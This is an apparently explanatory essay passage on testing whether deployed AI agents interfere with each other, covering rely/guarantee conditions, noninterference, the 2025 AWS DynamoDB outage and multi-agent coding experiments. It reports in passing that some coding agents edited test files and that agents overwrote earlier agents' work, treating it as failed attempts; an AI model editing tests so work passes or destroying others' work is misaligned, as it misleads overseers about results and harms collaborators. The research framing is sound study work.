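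Two of the retailer's assumptions can be checked without a test, so it shouldn't simply test the top three. An engineer can confirm from the code that the reordering agent doesn't learn about cancellations, then fix this by having the agent check the order records. Adding up the clerk's workload shows that the clerk can't keep up. The retailer therefore chooses to test the assumptions about forecasts, the bank balance and the word "available". It still has to reword them, partly as rely conditions, so that a test can prove them wrong.

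The scores are rough judgements, and multiplying them makes them look more precise than they are. If one person changed their mind and raised the uncertainty score for the assumption about the clerk from 3 to 4, that assumption would tie with the one about "available".

### Choosing a method and deciding when to stop

A team with only an hour should hold a premortem. If it has a few days, one or two people can also read the plan the way Dewar and colleagues suggest. STPA makes sense when the team has weeks and someone trained in it, or when a mistake could injure people or cost more than the company can afford. A company that can undo any mistake the same day probably doesn't need it. The retailer pays non-refundable deposits, so it has good reason to apply STPA at least to the actions that move money.

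The choice of method also depends on how many owners the agents have. STPA requires detailed knowledge of what each agent can do and what information it acts on, which an owner usually has only for its own agents. SAST is a better fit where several owners have agreed on common rules, because each owner can form a group and state what it expects of the others without handing over its software. In an open environment, where the other owners may be unknown, Assumption-Based Planning has the advantage of being designed for conditions the planner can't control.

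No method can show that a list is complete. If two groups search separately, though, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of assumptions each group found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. The retailer's premortem and STPA each found five, with four in common, so N is about 6.25. The two groups had found six between them, which suggests that almost nothing was missing, but the checklist then added a seventh. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every assumption is equally easy to find, but both groups notice the obvious ones and overlook the same obscure ones, so the estimate tends to be too low. A large overlap is therefore only weak evidence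 that the list is complete, though a small one is still a good reason to keep looking.

In practice, planners can stop when someone who hasn't seen the list searches the plan and finds nothing that would change it. Dewar and colleagues think working on the most important assumptions already found matters more than catching every one in a single round, since the list carries over to the next round and grows. They set no maximum length, though they say 2,000 assumptions is clearly too many. They advise planners to keep doubtful entries and get approval from the organisation's leaders before cutting any. The retailer should search again whenever it adds an agent or gives an existing one a new power.

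## Writing an assumption so that a test can refute it

The retailer can't yet test its assumption that the reordering agent forecasts demand well while prices change every hour, because nobody has decided what "well" means. The assumption that "the agents will not interfere" is even harder to test. If the share of products in stock drops from 97% to 88% in a joint run, the pricing team can blame an odd week, argue that 88% is good enough, or point out that its agent changed only prices. Nobody can settle the argument, because the assumption doesn't specify which resource must stay undisturbed, which changes count as disturbance, or over what period.

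Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that run at the same time on shared data. They produced three exact definitions that planners can use in a deployment plan.

### Checking each step on paper

Susan Owicki and David Gries built on a notation that Tony Hoare had developed for programs that run alone:

{P} S {Q}

This means that if P is true before program S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. A proof about a longer program also gives, for each step T, a statement pre(T) that must be true when the step begins. Under the definition that Owicki and Gries (1976) gave in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, a step T in one program does not interfere with the proof of another program S if

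{Q ∧ pre(T)} T {Q}, and

{pre(S′) ∧ pre(T)} T {pre(S′)} for every step S′ of S,

where ∧ means "and". In words, T can run at any moment without spoiling S's result or anything S needs to be true along the way. Programs are interference-free if no step of one interferes with the proof of another. T may still change data that S uses. Adding 1 to x does no harm if S needs x to be at least y, but it does if S needs x to equal y.

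This paper check can catch failures that a trial run misses. The retailer's cash and reordering agents passed their joint run with £230,000 in the bank, but they would fail with £210,000, because the reordering agent's £20,000 deposit would leave £190,000, which is below the cash agent's £200,000 minimum. The paper check catches this because it covers every opening balance the cash agent would accept, not just the one used in the trial run.

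The retailer could let the reordering agent pay only when the account holds at least £220,000, but the agent must check the balance and pay in a single action that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, the refunds agent might pay out £15,000 between the check and the payment.

Owicki and Gries warned that testing rarely uncovers every mistake in parallel programs, because the interactions that would reveal a mistake may not occur during the test. Their check is mechanical, but it requires a proof for each program, and nobody has one for a language-model agent. Leslie Lamport, who had worked on a similar method, later changed his mind. In comments on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, he wrote that he, Owicki and Gries had "just messed things up", and recommended a single statement about the whole system that every step must preserve. For the bank account, the statement is that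 the balance never falls below £200,000. A monitor can check the balance without any information about how the agents work.

### Stating what each agent needs and promises

With Owicki and Gries's method, developers finish their programs and only then find out whether the proofs clash. Cliff Jones thought this unacceptable for large projects, because a late failure could undo everything built on a mistaken assumption. Jones (1983), in *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, proposed agreeing on the permitted interference first. A rely condition states what an agent needs the others not to do while it works, and a guarantee states what the agent promises the others about its own actions. Both compare the shared data before a change, σ, with the data after it, σ′:

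- rely(σ, σ′) must be true of every change that others make.
- guar(σ, σ′) must be true of every change that the agent itself makes.

In one of Jones's examples, several programs search different parts of a list for the earliest item with some property. They share a number t, the earliest position found so far. Each program relies on its part of the list staying the same and on t never rising (t′ ≤ t). Each guarantees that it will only lower t, and only to the position of an item with the property.

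Programs can run together if each one's guarantee implies every other one's rely condition:

guar_i(σ, σ′) ⇒ rely_j(σ, σ′) for all i ≠ j

Jones described programs that meet this rule as able to "coexist". Anything outside the group that changes the same data must also respect the rely conditions. Once everyone agrees on the conditions, each team can work separately. A team can also replace its agent with one that needs less or promises more, without asking the others to recheck their work.

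Jones interpreted a specification with neither condition as relying on everything else staying the same and guaranteeing nothing in return. A plan that lists four separate approvals treats its agents in much the same way. Two such agents break the rule as soon as they can change the same data, because each is allowed to make any change while the other relies on there being none.

A tester can refute a guarantee by observing a single change that it forbids. A log of values before and after each change is enough to detect one. But Jones had applied the method only to a narrow class of problems, and it did not yet handle deadlock, in which programs wait for one another forever.

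### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a clash between ordinary programs, none of them AI, caused a long outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) explains how it happened. A program called the DNS Planner regularly wrote plans for which machines should receive requests to DynamoDB, an AWS database service. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put these plans into effect by updating the same address records. They worked independently so that the system could survive a failure. The outage began as follows:

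1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, then ran into unusually long delays while updating the records.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
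5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the address no longer led to any machines.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the address information in just over two and a half hours, but other AWS services had problems until the following afternoon. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* reports that some customers had trouble for up to 15 hours.

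The missing conditions are short. Number the plans in the order the Planner wrote them, and let v be the number of the plan in force at an address, and v′ the number after another program acts. From its check until its last update, an Enactor applying plan n relied on this:

v < n ⇒ v′ < n

In words, if the plan in force is older than n, the other programs leave it older than n. No other Enactor could promise that, because its job was to apply newer plans. The clean-up also had a rely condition. If it was going to delete every plan numbered below d, it needed this:

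v ≥ d ⇒ v′ ≥ d

That is, nobody replaces a plan that the clean-up will keep with one that it will delete. The delayed Enactor did exactly that.

Both problems would disappear if every Enactor guaranteed that v′ ≥ v. An Enactor can guarantee this by comparing plan numbers in the same uninterruptible action as the update. The clean-up's condition then holds, and a delayed Enactor no longer depends on the others waiting. The Enactors already made each update as a transaction, which kept the records consistent when two of them worked on the same address. However, they compared plans only once, before the first update.

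An engineer could test the condition by pausing one Enactor just after its check, letting another apply a newer plan, and then resuming the first. When the first Enactor applied its older plan, the plan number would fall, making v′ ≥ v false. This test would expose the fault without the clean-up or an outage. Ordinary load testing would probably have missed it, because AWS describes the interaction between the two Enactors as unlikely.

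These conditions are much easier to write after the outage than before it. The engineers had anticipated old plans replacing new ones and had added a check to prevent it, but the check's result didn't stay true for as long as the Enactor relied on it. Planners should look for the same weakness in any agent that reads something, spends time deciding, and then acts on what it read.

### Conditions for pricing and reordering

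The retailer's reordering agent makes its forecasts at midnight. Suppose it records f, the price it used in each product's forecast, where the pricing agent can read it but not change it. An engineer's first attempt at a rely condition is that no price change exceeds 5%. But twelve rises of 5% in a row would increase a price by about 80% without breaking that condition. Jones avoided this trap by requiring rely conditions to be transitive, so that if two changes in a row are each acceptable, their combined effect is too. The engineer therefore compares the price p with the forecast price instead of the previous price:

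|p − f| ≤ 0.05f ⇒ |p′ − f| ≤ 0.05f

If a price starts within 5% of the forecast price, the pricing agent must keep it there until the next forecast. The agent guarantees that every new price will be within 3% of the forecast price, which meets this requirement with a small margin.

The pricing agent also needs to know when a product was unavailable. It learns from sales how customers respond to prices, but an empty shelf produces no sales whatever the price, so the agent might cut the price of a product that has run out. The reordering agent affects stock and therefore the sales records, so its cell in the interaction map should contain "change" as well as "read". It can guarantee that it will mark the hours when a product was unavailable to buy, if the retailer gives it permission to add those marks. A guarantee that shelves will never be empty isn't possible, since some products run out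 even when the reordering agent runs alone.

| Agent | Rely condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | The sales records mark every hour in which a product was out of stock before the next price decision | Every new price is within 3% of the price in the latest forecast |
| Reordering | Prices stay within 5% of the price in the latest forecast | It marks every hour in which a product was out of stock before the next price decision |

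The retailer can now rewrite its assumption: "While every price stays within 5% of the price in the latest forecast, the reordering agent keeps at least 95% of products in stock over four simulated weeks." The team can find the price limit by running the reordering agent alone with larger and larger price changes until the share of products in stock falls below 95%.

If a joint run ends with 88% in stock, testers can now use the log to help explain why. If it contains a price 8% away from the forecast, the pricing agent broke its guarantee. The pricing team needs to fix that, and the run has not yet refuted the assumption. If every price stayed within 3% of the forecast, the assumption is false, and the reordering agent needs something its team didn't write down, perhaps a limit on how often prices change.

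### Promises that depend on each other

The pricing agent and the reordering agent can each do their job properly only if the other keeps its promise. In *Open Systems in TLA*, Abadi and Lamport (1994) give a rule for combining specifications that depend on each other in this way. They point out that no system works as intended in sufficiently hostile surroundings, so a useful specification has to include assumptions about the system's surroundings.

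Circular promises can be safe, depending on what the agents promise. Suppose each agent promises not to do something harmful as long as the other has kept its own promise. If both promises hold at the start, neither agent can break its promise first. To rule out both breaking their promises at the same moment, each agent must keep its promise for at least one step after the other fails.

This reasoning doesn't work for promises that something will eventually happen. For example, the cash agent might promise to release money if the reordering agent confirms an order, while the reordering agent promises to confirm the order if the cash agent releases the money. If both wait forever, neither has broken its promise, but the shelves stay empty. At least one agent has to promise to act first.

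A test also can't refute the assumption that an agent will "eventually" act, because the agent might still act after the test ends. If the assumption sets a deadline, such as "the cash agent approves or rejects every order within ten minutes", a tester can refute it by finding one order still undecided after ten minutes.

### Information that should not spread

Rely and guarantee conditions work well for shared data, but they can miss information leaks. Suppose the refunds agent writes private notes when customers mention an illness, and the retailer wants those notes to have no effect on prices. The pricing agent could keep every price within 3% of the forecast price and still charge sick customers more.

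Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for cases like this. It is a stricter and more specific idea than the assumption of non-interference in a deployment plan. A group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ if

wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence of actions w and every user u in G′.

Here p_G(w) is the same sequence with all of G's actions removed, and the double brackets stand for what u sees after the sequence. This means nobody in G′ would see any difference if G had done nothing. Another version removes only some of G's actions, such as writing the notes.

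The definition translates directly into a test. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the definition as an experiment in which an observer tries to distinguish the full sequence from the shortened one. The retailer could replay a week with and without the notes and compare the prices. If the agents always respond the same way to the same inputs, any difference means the notes leaked.

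Noninterference is usually too strict for shared data. When the refunds agent returns a coat to stock, the reordering agent is supposed to notice, but under the definition that counts as interference. Rushby also covers cases where information may pass only through an approved channel, as when a device must encrypt a message before it reaches a network. The retailer could let the pricing agent see a weekly refund total but not the notes.

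Language-model agents make the replay harder to interpret because they can respond differently to the same input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) explain in *A General Theory of Security Properties* that Goguen and Meseguer's definition applied only to systems without such variation. Daryl McCullough's extension requires that if someone adds or removes confidential inputs in a possible run, there is still a possible run in which outsiders see exactly what they saw before. No finite number of tests can strictly refute this, because a run that hasn't appeared yet might still be possible. A tester can instead repeat both replays many times and compare how often each price appears, but may miss a small leak.

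### Secure parts that leak together

McCullough also found that systems that each satisfy his extended definition can still leak when connected. For example, two programs might send confidential messages at unpredictable times. At the end of each day, each program publishes only whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even. Alone, neither reveals anything about the messages it received, because an extra message sent could cancel out an extra one received.

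When the two programs are connected so that each sends messages only to the other, every message between them adds one to both counts, so the published results match. If a customer then sends one confidential message to the first program, the results differ, and anyone who reads both learns that a message arrived. Each program passed its own check because its private messages could vary freely, which they can't do once the programs are connected.

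Feedback is often the reason a property fails when systems are connected. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving*, showed that McCullough's property still holds when one system passes its output to the next in a chain, but not in general when the second also sends something back. In earlier work, Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference still holds when systems are composed without feedback, and gave a method of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. McCullough's answer, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), was restrictiveness, a different property that still holds when systems are connected.

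In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs can be insecure when they run in parallel, even if each satisfies a form of noninterference that several security tools enforce.

Jones's rule avoids this problem because his conditions apply to individual changes. A run is acceptable if none of its changes breaks a condition, regardless of which other runs were possible. McCullough's property does depend on the other possible runs, and connecting systems can rule some of them out. McLean notes that Abadi and Lamport's approach to composition does not cover such properties for the same reason. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, argued that properties which composition always preserves can be too restrictive for the individual parts, and used rely and guarantee conditions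 to account for how the parts connect. The retailer should repeat the leak test on the connected system, even if every agent has passed it alone.

### Can a language-model agent guarantee anything?

One objection is that a language-model agent can't give a guarantee. An instruction to keep prices within 3% of the forecast is only a request, and the agent may misread it, forget it during a long task, or follow a conflicting instruction in something it reads. Testing can't rule out these errors. If the pricing agent makes 1,000 test decisions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent decisions. At that rate, 2,000 products with hourly price changes would get about 144 bad prices a day.

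The objection is right about the model, but the retailer can get the guarantee from a small conventional program between the agent and the price list that rejects any price more than 3% from the forecast. The agent can then propose any price without breaking the guarantee. The idea is much older than language models. Jones observed that programs written as though they run alone share a machine, and that the operating system is responsible for keeping other programs from disturbing them. In Goguen and Meseguer's model, a table records what each user may do, and a forbidden command can leave the system unchanged. After the 2025 outage, AWS planned a similar outside limit for its load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. The limit would restrict how much capacity one balancer could remove when health checks failed.

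The limit must cover every way the agent can produce the same result. If the pricing agent can also issue discount codes, it can charge customers 20% less without changing a listed price. Rushby warned that access controls can comply with the wording of a policy and still defeat its purpose. The limit must also use the forecast price at the moment of the change, because an earlier check could be out of date, as it was with the Enactors.

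Such a program can't enforce every promise. It can block a bad price, but it can't make the reordering agent place an order on time or determine whether one agent's explanation to another is true. The retailer can have a simpler program place a standard order if the deadline passes without one, and can have the agent that receives an explanation check it against the original records. Where neither is possible, the plan should give a measured error rate rather than a guarantee, and the other agents must be able to tolerate that many errors.

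## Testing whether agents damage each other's work

The basic test of whether agents interfere with each other compares each agent's results when it works alone with its results in joint runs. Agents also make mistakes of their own, so the tester first has to work out how much of a drop in results those mistakes could explain.

### Comparing agents alone and together

Suppose the fictional retailer simulates four weeks of trading many times. The pricing agent succeeds in a run if it reaches its profit target, and the reordering agent succeeds if it keeps at least 95% of products in stock. When each agent works alone, with a simple fixed rule replacing the other, the pricing agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the reordering agent in 80%.

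If neither disturbs the other, how often should both succeed in a joint run? The pricing agent fails in 10% of runs and the reordering agent in 20%. If they never fail in the same run, 30% of runs contain a failure and both succeed in the other 70%. If the pricing agent fails only when the reordering agent does too, 20% of runs contain a failure and both succeed in 80%. For solo success rates a and b, the general rule is

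a + b − 1 ≤ P(both succeed) ≤ min(a, b)

where min(a, b) is the smaller of the two rates. With unrelated failures the answer would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, but the retailer doesn't have to assume that. Without interference, the result should lie between 70% and 80% however the agents' errors are related.

Now suppose both agents succeed in 108 of 200 joint runs, or 54%. The margin of error on that figure is about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true rate is probably between 47% and 61%. The solo baselines are measurements too, and their errors also count. If p is the joint success rate, and n_a, n_b and n are the numbers of solo and joint runs, the margin on the shortfall from 70% is

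1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n_a + b(1 − b)/n_b + p(1 − p)/n]

With 200 solo runs for each agent, the margin is about 10 points. The shortfall is therefore 16 points, give or take 10, which is good evidence of interference. With only 30 solo runs each, the margin would be 19 points, and the same 54% would not show whether the agents interfered with each other.

A joint result between 70% and 80% wouldn't prove that the agents don't interfere with each other. If both tend to fail in the same weeks, they should succeed together in nearly 80% of runs, and interference could lower that to 72% without anyone noticing. The retailer should also record how often each agent succeeds in the joint runs. If the reordering agent drops from 80% to 58% while the pricing agent stays at 90%, the retailer knows which agent's work is being damaged.

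Separate records matter more as the number of agents grows. Without interference, the lower limit on a group's joint success rate is 100% minus the sum of the agents' solo failure rates. For 20 agents that each succeed 95% of the time alone, this limit is zero, so even a joint success rate of zero could not show interference.

### Changes that merge cleanly and then fail

Most published experiments of this kind use coding agents, because automated tests can quickly check whether the combined code works. Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways two changes can clash. In a text conflict, the changes overlap and Git can't combine them. In a build conflict, Git combines them but the program won't compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but does the wrong thing. Only text conflicts show up when someone merges the changes.

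Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example in which two agents change the same price service. One agent speeds up the service by saving a copy of each price it looks up, and changes the existing update function to discard the copy when a price changes. The other agent, which hasn't seen this change, adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. Both changes work alone and merge without a text conflict. But when a bulk update cuts a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns the saved price of 100.

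To detect such failures, Xia and colleagues test each agent's change alone, then merge those same changes and run the same tests again. They count

Δ = |F_merged \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

which is the number of tests that fail after the merge but pass with either change alone. This is stricter than comparing success rates, because reusing the same changes means that an agent's luck on a fresh attempt can't explain the difference.

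The researchers' first results greatly overstated how much the agents interfered with each other. They had tested each change alone against only its own task's tests, but had tested the merged changes against both tasks' tests. If one agent's change already broke a test for the other task, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. Once the researchers discarded those edits and ran both sets of tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared. A company would make the same mistake if it judged each agent alone by its own team's checklist but judged the agents together by every team's checklist.

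After the correction, Xia and colleagues found interference in one of 834 runs on 417 pairs of tasks taken from real changes to Django, a widely used web framework. They also built 36 tasks around 12 real Django functions. A script renamed a function, gave it a new required input or changed what it returned, while an agent wrote new code that relied on the old version. In 105 of 108 runs, the agent's code passed alone, merged cleanly and then failed.

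Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents interfere with each other in practice. Human reviewers had already approved the real changes, and the researchers kept only pairs whose original versions merged without a text conflict, so most clashes had probably been removed before the experiment began. The constructed tasks were designed to contain a clash. Measuring the practical rate, which lies between the two figures, would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

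When the agent received a short message describing the scripted change, 89 of the 108 constructed runs succeeded. The researchers generated that message from the finished change, so it was complete and correct. Agents that are still working can describe only their plans or a half-finished change.

### Two agents compared with one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, the agents had to add different features to separate copies of the same starting code, and they could message each other at any time. They succeeded only if the merged code passed the tests for both features. The researchers had written a joint solution for every set of features, so every task was solvable.

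For comparison, a single agent built both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, completed about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half as many as a single agent. Khatua and colleagues put the drop at 30% on average in their summary, at about 50% for the leading models, and at 41% for all five models when every level of difficulty counts equally. For GPT-5, completed tasks fell from 315 to 183, or 42%. Since the same experiment can produce such different percentages, testers should publish the success rates for pairs and for single agents as well as the drop.

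The single agent in this experiment had twice the work of either agent in the pair and could see both requests, so it isn't a solo baseline for either of them. The drop reflects both interference and the disadvantage of splitting information between two agents. This makes it more useful for deciding whether to use two agents at all than for measuring interference.

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall would happen without interference, because each added agent is another that can fail. If agents succeeded independently, a 68.6% rate for a pair would mean about 83% for each agent, so three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests some interference, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

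Messages reduced text conflicts for most models but didn't significantly improve success. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages, mostly about which lines each would edit in a function that groups items. They never settled whether the function should treat "CA" and "ca" as the same value by default. One agent set the default correctly, while the other reported the opposite setting. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents were much better at agreeing on where to edit than on what the code should do.

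*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that receive requests from different people and may not know about each other. It uses 155 pairs of requests. In 85 pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone reconciles them. For instance, one developer might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters while another wants it in descending order, so both agents rewrite the same line. The researchers call these pairs "contradictory", but they checked that one solution could satisfy both requests. In the other 70 pairs, the agents' code has to work together, for example because one agent writes a function that the other's code calls.

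The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the 155 pairs, 50 with clashing edits and 35 with connected code. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests.

| How the agents worked | Clashing edits | Connected code |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
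| Two at once, able to exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Six combinations of other models and agent software showed the same pattern, with average success falling from 60% to 19% on clashing edits and from 72% to 53% on connected code. The researchers chose pairs that needed coordination, so these rates don't measure how often such cases arise.

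The two types of request also failed differently. In 58% of the failures on clashing edits, each agent's change passed its own tests but no way of combining the changes worked, and nearly all of these failures involved a text conflict. In 53% of the failures on connected code, the changes merged cleanly but then broke because a name, an input or a data format didn't match between the two halves. An owner who checks only for text conflicts would miss this second kind of failure.

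The messages might have helped more if the agents had read them in time. Opus 4.8 agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but about a third of their messages went unread, and the recipient read fewer than a quarter before making its first edit.

Taking turns worked much better, although it let one agent destroy the other's work. When edits clashed, the second agent overwrote the first agent's work in 23% of hand-offs. The first agent's request passed its tests in 37% of runs after an overwrite and 73% otherwise. The second agent did about as well as usual after an overwrite. Showing an agent the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often treated the earlier edits as failed attempts at their own task and replaced them.

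Taking turns also slows the work. Subramanian and colleagues simulated turn-taking on 19,397 real pull requests from 97 repositories. Handling them strictly one at a time prevented any two open pull requests from changing the same file, but the work typically took 167% longer. Delaying only the pull requests that a model predicted would overlap removed about 92% of the overlaps and added 65% to the time.

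### Do agents from different products clash more?

Subramanian and colleagues ran trial merges of real pull requests. Text conflicts occurred in 48 of 115 pairs written by different coding-agent products (41.7%), compared with 119 of 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%). These results seem at first to show that mixing products causes more conflicts. Xu and colleagues, who reported them in July 2026, treated the gap as a real difference because the 95% confidence intervals (33% to 51% and 17% to 23%) don't overlap.

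By October, the same three researchers had changed their minds. Confidence intervals account for chance but not for differences between repositories. Projects that use several products may be busier, for example, or have more people working on the same files. So the researchers looked at 60 repositories where they could test both a mixed pair and a same-product pair. Mixed pairs conflicted in 26 of them and same-product pairs in 17. In 15 repositories only the mixed pair conflicted, and in six only the same-product pair did. If mixing made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

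Some products' pull requests also conflict more often than others', whichever product's pull requests they are paired with. From those rates alone, the researchers expected 37.4% of the mixed pairs to conflict, not far below the 41.7% they observed. They now say they "do not claim a cross-vendor penalty". Mixing products could still increase conflicts substantially, since 60 repositories are too few to rule that out. All these figures cover only text conflicts.

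### Whether better models remove the problem

If agents interfere with each other because they are clumsy, the interference should disappear as models improve. An experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026 partly supports this. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, with a separate virtual machine for each agent and a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic measured what share of the agents' pull requests ended up in the main version of the game, and how much of the code in a typical agent's files came from other agents.

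Agents based on the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but left most of their changes unmerged. With 80 agents each, the two swarms opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them. Changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and merged most of their changes.

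Sonnet 5's result shows that interference on shared files isn't inevitable. But the results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview show that agents can also improve their merge rate by avoiding shared work instead of getting better at it. Avoiding shared work may be a sensible way to organise a project, but it won't help when two requests need the same code. Mediratta and colleagues tested this case with Opus 4.8, and only 16% of pairs succeeded when the agents worked at the same time without knowing about each other.

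Models that code well don't reliably coordinate well either. Among the five models that Khatua and colleagues tested, MiniMax-M2 was a middling coder, but its success rate fell by the largest proportion when it worked in pairs. The weakest coder's success rate fell by the smallest proportion, though it was already low when the model worked alone.

A swarm can merge its changes and still produce poor work. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves, and different instructions for organising the team made little difference. The agents were all building the same game, which is easier than the case where Anthropic gave agents contradictory instructions.

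Agents have less trouble when they don't depend on one another's work. Anthropic also asked a swarm of 45 agents to search 15 software projects for security flaws, a task in which a flaw missed by one agent didn't spoil another's search. In the parts of the code that separate agents had also searched, the swarm found about as many flaws as the separate agents did for the same amount of text processed.

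A model upgrade gives an owner reason to repeat the joint runs and record both how often the agents succeed and how much they share. If the new agents avoid shared files, the coexistence assumption remains untested for any job that requires sharing.

### When undoing another agent's work is routine

A test can also report damage where there is none. Wikipedia's editors run approved programs, called bots, that do repetitive jobs such as fixing links and removing vandalism. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On average over that decade, each bot on English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits 105 times, while each human editor undid other humans' edits three times. Some exchanges continued for years. The researchers concluded that even bots designed to cooperate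 can end up in continuous disagreement.

Tsvetkova and colleagues qualified their findings by noting that Wikipedia's bots make far more edits than people and that a smaller share of the bots' edits undo someone else's. Most of the apparent disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and the team believed it had stopped after Wikipedia moved those links to a central database in 2013.

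*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examined what the bots were doing when they appeared to be fighting. In one case, human editors renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States and later changed the name back. Each time, a bot updated an old address so that it led readers straight to the current title. The second bot's edit exactly reversed the first's, but both bots ran the same code and did what their owners intended.

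Across seven language editions of Wikipedia, one bot undid another's edit in 561,936 cases, and 95.8% of these were this kind of upkeep of addresses and language links. In 94% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never undid the other bot's edit on that page. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that at most 4% of the cases were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%. Both have worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code, so others can check how they classified the cases.

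Real conflicts were rare but could last a long time. Mathbot wrote links in a long form that FrescoBot kept shortening, and the two undid each other's edits 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. In 2016, a fault made CyberBot II delete parts of references it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. The two undid each other's edits 396 times on 15 pages. CyberBot II's edit notes still described each deletion as a rescue, because its developer had written them to describe the bot's intended task. Anyone who sorted the edits by their notes alone would have counted the damage as routine work.

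When the cash agent cancels a supplier order, it undoes the reordering agent's work, but the cancellation does no harm if the shop already had enough stock. The retailer would therefore overstate the damage if it counted every cancellation. It could also miss damage if it relied on the cash agent's stated reasons. It should check whether the product ran out after each cancellation.

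## Testing for feedback through a market: automated trading

A trading firm can't arrange a joint run, because most of the other programs in its market belong to competitors. Its program never exchanges messages with theirs, but every trade changes the price and the volume (the amount traded), which nearly all of the programs read. An interaction map of the market would have "read, change" in both columns for every program.

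When a program sells shares, it takes the best price any waiting buyer has offered. Once that buyer's order is filled, it sells to the next buyer at a lower price. Other programs respond to the drop, some by selling to limit their losses and others by buying because the shares now look cheap. Their orders move the price again, and the first program reads the new price before its next sale. This is a feedback loop, in which one agent's action changes what others do, and their response changes what the first agent does next. The price settles if the responses mostly oppose the original change, but a modest sale can turn into a collapse if they mostly add to it.

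### A program that sells 9% of the volume

Suppose a program has a large number of futures contracts to sell. Each minute it sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, on the theory that a busy market can absorb more. Volume is 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program sells 900. Buyers who want to keep the contracts will take up to 1,000 a minute, so they can absorb all 900. Then some fast trading programs start passing the same contracts back and forth, and volume triples to 30,000. The first program now sells 2,700 a minute. Buyers who want to keep the contracts will still take only 1,000, so the other 1,700 go to traders who are trying to resell them, and the price drops.

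The program followed its rule perfectly. The rule depended on an assumption that failed: that volume measures the market's ability to absorb sales.

The program's own sales can raise volume too. Let N be the volume that has nothing to do with the program, and c the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within a minute, including the program's own sale. Its sales in minute t are then

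s_t = 0.09 × (N + c × s_{t−1})

Each extra contract the program sells in one minute leads it to sell 0.09c more in the next. If c is 5, that is 0.45 contracts, so the effect fades, and with N at 10,000, sales settle at about 1,640 a minute. If c is 10, they settle at 9,000 a minute. Once c exceeds about 11, each extra sale leads to more than one further sale, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts.

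A tester can measure this effect without knowing c. In a simulated market where the other programs respond, the tester makes the program sell 100 extra contracts in one minute and counts how many more it sells in the next minute than in an otherwise identical run. The disturbance will fade if the count is 45 and grow if it is 108. Replaying a recorded trading day gives a count of zero, because the traders in a recording can't respond.

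The fictional retailer's pricing agent could also get into a loop. If it always charges 2% less than its rival, and the rival's agent always charges 3% less than the retailer, each round multiplies the price by 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95. A £100 coat would cost about £60 after ten rounds. If each midnight's forecast starts from the latest price, the retailer's rule that prices must stay within 3% of the forecast price would slow the fall but not stop it. A fixed minimum price, such as what the retailer paid for the coat, would stop the fall.

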